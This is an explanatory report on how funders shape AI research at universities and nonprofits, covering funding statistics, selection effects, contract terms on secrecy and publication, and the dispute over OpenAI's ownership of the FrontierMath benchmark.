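# How Funders Influence Decisions at Universities and Nonprofit AI Organisations

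## Who pays for AI research outside companies, and what counts as funder influence

Universities and nonprofit organisations study how artificial intelligence systems work, where they fail and how governments might regulate them. Little of this work earns money, so the institutions rely on philanthropists, companies and governments for funding or other resources, such as computing power and data. These funders often have a stake in the findings. For example, a company may fund research on its own products, or a government may fund research relevant to its own policies.

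Funder influence is any effect of a funder's support on an institution's decisions, whether or not the funder intended it. Most of the effects covered by this broad definition are harmless, such as a university studying AI in elections because a foundation paid for the study. Disputes begin when people suspect that funding led an institution to change a finding, silence a critic or close a project, and those involved seldom agree on what happened.

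### Companies, governments and philanthropists

Companies spend far more on AI research than anyone else, mostly in their own laboratories. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) estimates in *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* that companies both paid for and performed $62.4 billion of AI research and development in the United States in 2023. This figure is uncertain because more than half of it comes from imputation and reweighting for companies that did not respond. NCSES reported $29 billion for 2021, but that estimate excluded the smallest companies.

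University accounts record little research money from companies. US universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in the 2024 fiscal year, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Federal agencies paid 66% of it, the universities themselves 22%, businesses 5% and nonprofit organisations 3%. Computer science is only a proxy for AI, because much of it has nothing to do with AI and much AI research is done in engineering and medicine. The 5% is also an average, so a particular laboratory could still get almost all its money from one company.

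Published papers give a similar picture. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 61% of the papers it covers from leading AI conferences report funding, and about 10% report funding from the largest technology companies. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) looked for the funders of 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models, the large AI models that researchers adapt to many tasks. Public money alone supported 37% of the papers, a mixture of public and private money 12%, and private money alone (a category that includes foundations) under 3%. They could not identify a funder for the other 48%, in most cases because the paper had no acknowledgement to read.

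*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) lists what companies gain from university partnerships, according to earlier research: access to public research funds, public trust, a higher perceived value for the company, and contact with people they may later hire. The academics get proprietary data, expensive equipment and a better chance that somebody will use their work.

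Governments state their aims openly. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), a White House report to Congress, describes federal AI research as complementing industry's and serving US "global dominance in AI", economic competitiveness and national security. It reports that agencies had about $3.9 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025. Not all of this money was for universities. The President requested $2.8 billion for 2026, but this is a poor guide to what agencies received, because Congress funded most research agencies at much higher levels than he proposed, according to Agarwal's *Congress Wraps Up FY26 Science and Education Funding Bills* (2026), written for the Association of American Universities. The Department of Defense is the largest federal funder of university computer science.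 It provided $1.15 billion in fiscal 2024, compared with $0.91 billion from the National Science Foundation, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

Philanthropy is harder to measure. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026) estimates that philanthropy supported $27.0 billion of basic and applied research across all the sciences at US universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024, or 21% of the total. By comparison, nonprofit organisations contribute only 3% of the funding for university computer science. Part of the gap is probably due to the Alliance including income from endowments that past donors built up, which a university would ordinarily record as its own funds.

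Philanthropy is the main source of money in some areas of AI research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). An outside tally on Manifund, a charitable funding site, finds only $324.3 million for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's public database, which evidently omits some grants. For comparison, businesses and nonprofit organisations together put $298 million into all of US university computer science in fiscal 2024, though the recipients differ.

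Foundations tend to look for work that others will not pay for. The Universities Research Association's *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026) summarises a forum where a programme officer from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which funds physics and astronomy among other things, listed the foundation's criteria. It considers whether the work fits its priorities, whether there is a gap it can fill, how likely a grant is to lead to further work, and sometimes timing.

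### What each form of support lets a funder control

A donor is a funder who makes gifts without receiving a product or service in return. Grants and contracts tie the money to a defined piece of work. Much of the support that companies give involves no money.

| Form of support | What the funder supplies | What the funder controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Money for any purpose | Whether to give again |
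| Restricted gift | Money for a purpose the donor specifies | The purpose, and whether to give again |
| Grant | Money for a proposed project, usually for a fixed term | The choice of project, its budget, the reports due and renewal |
| Contract | Payment for specified work | The task, the deadline and the product, and often the handling of data and drafts |
| In-kind support | Computing power, free model use or access to data | Which systems researchers can use, on what terms and for how long |

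Funders mix these forms. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $2,995,207 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that could spend the money largely as it chose. It also includes $70,000 for Epoch AI to improve FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models.

In practice, a funder's influence depends a lot on funding concentration, the degree to which an organisation relies on one or a few funders. An organisation that gets most of its budget as general support from a single foundation has a strong reason to care what that foundation thinks, even though no document obliges it to. A contract worth 2% of the budget may give the funder more formal control by specifying every deliverable, yet still leave the organisation free to give up the money.

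In-kind support can steer research simply by the form it takes. Trišović and Sivaloganathan point out that researchers can run any model they choose on a donated processor but can spend cloud credits only on one vendor's platform.

### One project from proposal to renewal

A hypothetical university group wants to measure how often language models mislead their users, and it checks what funders are offering before it writes a proposal. In 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences was offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap* for its faculty. The group's idea is close to that but not the same, so it writes its proposal around detection instead. Industry funders also choose topics. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, runs an AI Safety Fund that asked for proposals on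 biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and then gave 11 grantees more than $5 million, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Some funders get involved even earlier. Heising-Simons works mainly by invitation, and its officers refine an idea at length with researchers before asking for a formal proposal. Coefficient Giving also usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, though it runs some programmes that anyone can apply to. Influence at this stage leaves almost no evidence, because nobody records the proposals that researchers decide not to write. Over many grants, it can produce a selection effect, in which a field's findings shift because funders support some researchers and not others, even though nobody changes a result.

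Who works on the project then depends on the grant. Universities often pay only a small part of researchers' salaries, sometimes 5 to 10%, and grants cover the rest, Goldman (2025) reported in *Trump’s budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* after interviewing Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University. A funder can affect staffing without naming anyone. Erin Ingvalson of the University of Washington put a postdoctoral hire on hold when money for the post became uncertain, according to *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026).

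Our group also needs models to test and computers to run them on. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, acknowledges that universities lack the computing power and data to train people for large-scale model development. If the group wants to study a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the company's service, the company decides whether the group gets access, how much it can run and when access ends.

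A grant usually gives the funder no right to block a paper, but a contract may let a sponsor read the draft before publication. An academic who writes with company staff may also have to wait for the company to clear the paper. Stanford HAI's directors write that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes and stricter internal review for its papers.

The last stage is continuation, where the funder has the most freedom. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants for a series of international meetings on AI risk, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. An organisation funded for a year at a time must think about its next application soon after it starts spending. The funder can decline to renew without breaking any rule or giving a reason, and everyone on the project knows this while they are choosing what to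 test and how to phrase the results.

### Conflict of interest, influence and pressure

Bosten and Kleinberg take their definition of a conflict of interest from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). A person P has a conflict of interest if P "is in a relationship with another" that requires P "to exercise judgment in the other's behalf" and P "has a (special) interest tending to interfere with the proper exercise" of that judgment. An interest can be "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that tends to make P's judgment "less reliable than it would normally be".

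Both conditions have to hold. A professor who owns shares in an AI company has an interest, but no conflict so long as nobody depends on the professor's judgment about that company. The professor has a conflict as soon as a journal asks them to review a paper on the company's model, even if the review is scrupulously fair, because the term describes their position rather than their conduct. Bosten and Kleinberg apply the idea strictly, treating any academic with a company affiliation as conflicted. They find at least one company-affiliated author on more than a quarter of the papers they examined. Affiliations are easy to count, but counting them misses researchers whose only tie to a company is a grant.

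Bias is a systematic lean in a judgment or a result. It can come from a conflict of interest, or from a badly drawn sample in a study whose authors do not care how it turns out. Misconduct is a breach of the rules of research, such as inventing data or plagiarising. Conflicts of interest deserve attention because they raise the risk of both bias and misconduct. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely than studies with no industry funding to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. The analysis does not show which of those studies, if any, were flawed.

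Influence, pressure and self-censorship differ in who acts and what they do. Suppose a company gives a laboratory a year's free use of its model. The laboratory had planned to compare four companies' models but now studies only the free one, because the others cost money. This counts as funder influence, even though the company may never learn of it.

Suppose instead that a manager at the company reads a draft and writes that free use will stop unless the researchers remove an unflattering table. This is funder pressure, which means influence that a funder exerts on purpose through a demand, a condition or a threat. Such pressure is not always improper. For example, a restricted gift also carries a condition, but the university can read it before accepting.

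Researchers can censor themselves without a manager telling them to. For example, a doctoral student whose free access from a company is up for renewal in the spring might cut a table that could displease the company before anyone outside the laboratory sees it. The company's support has then changed the paper, even though the company asked for nothing.

### Grades of evidence

A funder influenced a decision if the institution would have decided differently without the funder's support. Nobody can observe this directly, so people offer four grades of evidence instead. Because the grades have different weaknesses, a case is strongest when several of them lead to the same conclusion.

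A written demand or a contract term is the best evidence of what a funder wanted or had the power to do. If a funder says in an authentic email that it will renew funding only if a table is deleted, that proves the funder applied pressure, but not that the pressure worked. The laboratory may have refused, or may already have cut the table because it contained an error. A contract term is weaker evidence of intent, because lawyers copy clauses from one agreement to the next and a sponsor can hold a right to review drafts for years without using it.

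Much of what funders and institutions tell each other is spoken, so often the only evidence is a participant's testimony. A researcher's testimony can establish what was said in a meeting and how it sounded to someone whose job depended on it, but the researcher can only guess at other people's motives. Witnesses also tend to have something at stake, whether they are a dean denying the story or a former employee telling it. Testimony is usually the only direct evidence of self-censorship.

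When a project closes soon after a gift arrives, the timing proves only the order of events. The Packard Foundation's second grant was half the size of its first. The foundation may have been disappointed, planned to taper its support, or moved the grant from one of its programmes to another, and the dates and amounts fit all three explanations. Timing is more useful for ruling explanations out, because a gift can't have caused a closure that the university had decided on before anyone mentioned the gift.

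A statistical association can reveal a pattern that no participant would notice. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging cloud or model credits from companies were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The comparison allowed for the source of funding, company co-authors, field and year. Perhaps the credits pushed researchers towards closed models, but researchers who already wanted a closed model had good reason to apply for credits, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The association also halves once the comparison allows for model size, and among papers with complete country data it falls to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. Even a more robust association would apply to the papers as a group, and could not show whether credits changed the choice of model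 in any one of them.

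## How funders shape research questions by choosing whom to support

The selection effect can raise the share of papers that favour industry even when every research group reports its results honestly. Suppose two groups study the same company's product with different methods. The first group's method gives results that favour industry 70% of the time, and the second group's 30%. If each group publishes 100 papers, 100 of the 200 favour industry, or 50%. The company then gives the first group enough money to triple its output. That group now publishes 300 papers, 210 of them favourable, while the second group's output stays the same. The share of favourable papers rises to 240 of 400, or 60%.

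The shift can persist after the company stops paying. Suppose both groups retire and 20 newcomers replace them, each learning one of the two methods in proportion to the papers published with it. Fifteen will use the first group's method and five the second's. If the company stops paying and each newcomer writes ten papers, 120 of the 200 papers will favour industry, which is still 60%. If the company instead keeps tripling the output of everyone who uses the first method, the share will rise to 330 of 500, or 66%.

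This arithmetic doesn't show that the company has done harm. If the first method is more accurate, the extra papers bring the literature closer to the truth. A reviewer who asks why the two methods disagree is also harder to mislead than one who counts papers.

### Selection without corruption

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that drug companies shaped medical research by choosing whom to fund, with fatal results. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and it gradually became the default even for researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large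 randomised trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, these drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before working with industry, and many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Holman and Bruner count this as selection because the companies stopped paying him rather than trying to change his mind. But any colleague who heard about it would have learned which findings could lose them funding, and that can lead to self-censorship.

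To show that selection is enough on its own, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whom money cannot sway. The simulation works as follows:

- **Choice of treatment.** Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving it succeeds 45% of the time, but the researchers do not know this. In each round they test whichever option they currently think better, share their data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
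- **Differences in method.** Each researcher's method has its own success rate for each option, which the simulation draws at random from around the true figure. Some researchers therefore honestly measure the drug as better than it is.
- **Funding.** The company funds any researcher whose method puts the drug's success rate more than a set margin above the true one. With a margin of 3 percentage points, that means above 48%. Funded researchers run extra trials in every round.
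- **Turnover.** Now and then a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies a colleague's method. A colleague who runs 10% of the trials has a 10% chance of being the model.

Even modest funding from the company made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. The funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not favour one method over another. The effect therefore requires three conditions: researchers use different methods, the profession rewards the most productive researchers, and the funder can choose whom to support.

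The simulated company knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform, which no real company does. But a real company can learn much of this by reading what researchers publish and renewing the grants it likes.

Adding an independent funder did not always help. A simulated public agency that supported the most productive researchers made matters worse, because many of them owed their productivity to the company. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials.

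A funder can shape research questions by choosing whom to support even if it is not a company and does not want a particular answer. A philanthropist who prefers one approach to AI safety changes which researchers train the next generation. So does a foundation that stops funding whole research areas, as Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest source of money, has done.

### Researchers who adapt

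Unlike the simulated researchers, who keep their methods for life, real ones can change direction to suit a funder. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. All belonged to one of six university research networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

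Many of the pressures researchers described came from universities and governments. National funders and universities reward "impactful" research, which in practice means applied work with partners outside academia. An academic's promotion or a network's funding may depend on bringing in such partners. Insecure jobs add to the pressure, because people who expect to move between universities and companies need to stay attractive to both. One humanities scholar described choosing a fundable research agenda for the sake of a career, and said that with a free choice "I'd look more like a traditional humanities scholar". Another had watched colleagues rebrand themselves as AI ethics researchers when money for the humanities shrank.

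Several interviewees thought the main risk was that companies would lose interest in their work, and worried that AI hype would raise expectations they could not meet. Others had changed their research agendas to match what industry wanted and thought this could stifle promising ideas. They resisted by disputing narrow definitions of AI and by making their projects sound closer to industry's interests. A relabelled project may continue unchanged, but it is hard to know how often that happens, since a researcher who promises a funder something usually has to deliver some of it.

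Berman and colleagues also noticed that academics described their goals in terms of "scale" and "generalisability", meaning that many people would use their algorithms or datasets in many settings. The researchers interpreted this as academics absorbing the commercial logic of technology firms. They may be right, but scientists valued general results long before software platforms existed.

The interviews are good evidence that some academics adapt to what they think funders want, but they cannot show how common this is. The researchers found participants partly through referrals from other participants, and their published summary does not include how many people made each point. Academics who had avoided industry might be easier to find outside the AI-branded networks, but the researchers interviewed nobody there.

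### How far company money reaches

For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. For many of the professors, they found too little information to tell whether they had received such funding. The last column below therefore gives the lowest and highest possible shares of funded professors, counting either none or all of the unknown cases as funded.

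| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The paper concludes that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". Its data support a weaker claim, because a professor counts as funded after a single award at any point in a career. The rate for ethics researchers is also the same as for AI researchers generally, so there is no sign that companies single out ethicists. If doctoral fellowships, internships and past jobs also count, the share with some financial tie to a technology company rises to 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories.

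In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with the main comparisons covering 2018 to 2022. They took funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that extracts them from acknowledgements. One person picked out the companies among the roughly 4,200 most frequent names, and software then searched the rarer names for matches. Although the title refers to Big Tech, the study classed any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the industry-funded papers include some funded by smaller companies. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, because Scopus did not cover it.

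The clearest difference was in citations. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. The study also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are less reliable because they match each group's h5-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, a calculation that favours small groups. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, so funding type explains about 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that the study states.

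The title's other two claims, about insularity and recency, rest on small differences. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups, but the other two groups showed an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group. Industry-funded papers cited works that were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for other funded papers and about 5 for unfunded ones. The gap between the two funded groups is less than seven weeks.

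Even the large difference in citations is not evidence of bias. Companies may choose researchers who are already well known, or pay for computing power that makes a paper better. They also fund popular subjects and produce widely cited tools, such as PyTorch, Meta's software library for building AI models. Holman and Bruner's mechanism would also raise citations, so the figures fit both a harmful explanation and an innocent one. More importantly, Gnewuch and Ruas did not record what any paper concluded, so a paper that damages a company's reputation counts the same as one that flatters it.

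### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla are better known for comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it could cite more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 published papers.

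Much of this was sound science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They looked instead for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The grants were also useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

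The brothers see a similar sequence in technology. Public opinion of technology companies soured in the later 2010s, and the companies then funded research on AI ethics. Amazon, for example, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation. The brothers do not claim that the companies meant to influence academia, because they could not prove it. Historians know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and no comparable litigation had exposed technology companies' research funding.

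Both industries funded research when they were under criticism, but the damning evidence against the tobacco industry is the record of how its lawyers chose projects. The paper has no equivalent record for technology grants, which is the main weakness of its comparison. Its most direct evidence of control is a set of leaked documents in which Google told scientists it employed to "strike a positive tone". The paper suggests, but does not show, that companies review university grants in a similar way.

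They also acknowledge that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that a recommendation algorithm has damaged democracy. In *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point*, the British anti-smoking charity ASH notes that tobacco kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users. It adds that some who draw the comparison mean the companies' tactics, not their products. Abdalla and Abdalla mean tactics too, but they say openly that they chose tobacco to "leverage the negative gut reaction" it produces. Academics at one conference rejected their paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams (2021) in *The paper has been very divisive*, an interview with Mohamed Abdalla.

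*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent version of the argument that depends less on tobacco. It applies Holman and Bruner's idea to technology companies and adds the concept of industrial distraction, which is sound research that draws attention away from a product by studying other causes of the same harm. Coca-Cola, for instance, funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

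They argue that social media companies have done something similar by supporting research on user behaviour rather than platform design. Facebook researchers argued in a published study that users were more responsible for polarisation than the algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false posts. Such studies can be correct and useful without examining platform design. Nearly all of this evidence concerns social media. AI companies have similar incentives and also control access to their products, which is a reason to look for the same pattern in AI research but doesn't prove that it exists.

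### What companies can offer

Even the critics want some collaboration to continue. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose completely separating industry from academia, because companies have data that researchers cannot get elsewhere and can turn academic ideas into products and policies. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most of the work technology companies fund is valuable. They would allow companies to fund work on technical problems, but would require researchers who study how the companies' technology affects society to be financially independent of them. They acknowledge that even these researchers may need a company's permission to examine its systems.

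Companies also know about problems that universities would struggle to discover. A firm whose model handles millions of requests a day sees rare failures that would never appear in a laboratory test, and can test a remedy on real users. An academic with access to those failures may ask better questions. Many projects would also not happen without company support, because there is too little public money. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, most of it presumably on products. US federal grants for research on misinformation totalled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

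A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election shows both the benefits and the risks. The academics could study what happened when Facebook changed real users' feeds, an experiment only Meta could make possible. Meta's president of global affairs said the results showed "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs" from the company's algorithms.

But Meta had chosen two lead academics with existing ties to the company, and it had to approve every experimental design. Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, which the published study did not disclose. Researchers led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued that changes to the algorithm during the study probably explained the findings. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, the original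 team replied that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but that the findings still held.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest questions for academics to ask before they accept such an offer. Do the restrictions on data prevent researchers from studying the most likely sources of harm? Can the company see the results first and then decide whether to continue? If it supplies processed data, how would anyone detect a processing error? Will other researchers get enough data to check the work? A company that intends a genuine collaboration should be able to answer these questions.

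### Telling useful steering from distortion

Every funder steers research, and a company that pays for work on a neglected problem may do a lot of good. Steering distorts research when it leaves a field with a less accurate picture than it would otherwise have had, or leaves an important question unstudied. Lists of grants and citation counts cannot show whether this has happened, though some other kinds of evidence could.

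Records of rejected applications can help show whether a company's funding changes researchers' work or the company selects researchers who already tend to reach favourable conclusions. Suppose a company's reviewers score proposals and it funds those above a cutoff. Researchers just above and just below the cutoff should be of similar quality, so if the funded ones go on to publish more favourable conclusions, the money has probably changed their work. If the two groups' later work looks alike, but the company consistently rejected high-scoring applicants with a history of critical findings, that suggests selection. Companies hold these records and have little reason to release them.

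It would also help to test the methods, as the 1989 heart trial did. If company-funded researchers mostly use one kind of safety test for AI models and others use another, an independent team could run both on the same models before release and see which better predicts the failures users later report. This is slow, but it measures accuracy directly, without anyone having to guess at motives.

It is harder to measure which questions funding leaves unstudied. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, argues that company money pulls the field towards large language models and away from subjects such as AI for environmental sustainability. The conference data offer only weak support. In industry-funded papers, 77% of citations go to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 72% in unfunded papers, and the same four fields lead in every group. But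 these fields are so broad that a paper improving a company's language model and one documenting its failures could fall into the same field. Testing Varma's claim would require classifying papers by research question, then finding out whether people who might have studied the neglected subjects had moved to company-funded work.

An experiment with the funding itself could provide the strongest evidence. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that a central body could manage industry's money for elite universities, though he doubted that this would happen, because many senior computer scientists have close ties to companies and whoever gives up the money first stands to lose most. Companies would still pay but would no longer choose the researchers, so comparing the body's grants with those that companies award directly would show how much that choice matters. The body would need to set its criteria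 carefully, because if it rewarded researchers for output that companies had already paid for, it would repeat the mistake of the public agency in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

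## Contract terms on secrecy, data and publication

A company's contract terms can affect what researchers publish even when the company has no say over who receives its money. The most important terms cover secrecy, ownership, the review of drafts, and control of data or models. All have ordinary commercial uses, so a university or nonprofit can rarely refuse them outright, but it can usually negotiate their scope.

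### What the terms permit and what to ask for instead

A confidentiality clause normally protects what the funder provides, such as an unreleased model or customers' records, and researchers have little reason to object. The clause does more damage when it also covers the results or the existence of the agreement, because readers then cannot take the funder's interest into account. An institution can ask for a specific list of what is secret and an end date for the secrecy. It can also insist on the right to disclose, from the start, the funder's name and any access the funder has to the data.

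Some companies accept much looser terms. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid the nonprofit Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results, whatever they were, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest problems, which was partly due to connection errors.

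Whoever owns the work decides who else can use it. The institution usually owns what it produces under a grant, but a funder who commissions a product usually owns that product. The owner of a test set can keep it from competitors and from researchers who want to check it for mistakes. The institution can offer to keep ownership and give the funder a licence, perhaps with a few months of early access. If the funder insists on owning the work, the institution can ask for a permanent right to use it, publish results from it and show it to outside reviewers in confidence.

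A right to review drafts lets the funder see a paper before publication, commonly for 30 to 90 days, so that it can remove its trade secrets or apply for a patent. A right to approve drafts lets the funder veto publication. The two clauses can look very similar, because the difference may be whether the authors need the funder's comments or its consent. Even a right to review can make the authors miss a conference deadline, and they may soften a draft because they know the funder will read it. A good clause sets a deadline after which the authors may publish, and limits the funder's objections to confidential information and patents. American universities have a further reason to refuse a veto, because research that a funder can suppress may lose its exemption from export controls.

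Control of data or models is the hardest term to negotiate, because a company often has it even if the contract doesn't grant it. The company can retire a model halfway through a study, or supply a sample of data that nobody outside can compare with the original. Researchers can ask for a fixed version of the model that stays available until others have had time to repeat the work. They can also ask to draw the sample themselves, or to have an outside auditor check it.

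The researchers may also have data to protect. To test a closed model, they have to send their test questions to the company that runs it. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, on another firm's servers for data security, but a closed model can't be run that way.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch studies AI progress and wanted a set of problems that the best models would mostly fail to solve. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them.

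Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch kept at least partly from OpenAI so that it could test OpenAI's models fairly. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

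Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not get it in time. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch received permission shortly before the presentation and added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

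Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), he also said Epoch had "a verbal agreement" with OpenAI that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Epoch published its fuller account of the terms the same month.

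Critics often conflated three complaints, though the evidence for each is different: that OpenAI's score was inflated, that Epoch had wronged its contributors, and that the benchmark was not independent.

### Was the score inflated?

Access to the solutions could have raised o3's score in two ways. OpenAI could have trained the model on them, so that it partly memorised the answers. OpenAI could also have tested many versions on the problems and kept the one that scored best, which tends to raise the score on those problems more than it improves the model's mathematical ability. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, prohibited only training.

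OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about training when his article appeared. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, which would rule out both. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set that it was still developing. Besiroglu had described that set as though it already existed. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly", though neither he nor the others offered evidence that it had.

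In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. The gap between this result and OpenAI's December score cannot show whether OpenAI gained anything from seeing the solutions, because the two tests differed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December and that the set of problems had changed since then. Epoch adds that OpenAI may have given its model better tools or more computing time, and that the December score may have come from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

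A holdout set gives a more direct test, because a model that has benefited from the solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer has never seen. In the first full version of the benchmark, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it had both the statements and the solutions for 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, and neither for the other 20. Epoch AI published results for two later OpenAI models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

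| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. The only difference favouring problems OpenAI had seen was on the easier tiers, and it was not statistically significant. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

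That is a fair reading, but the test could miss a small benefit from seeing the other solutions. If the two sets of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the withheld problems were probably easier, which could hide such a benefit. Running a rival company's model on both sets would help. If that model also scored higher on the withheld problems by the same margin, OpenAI's access probably made no difference.

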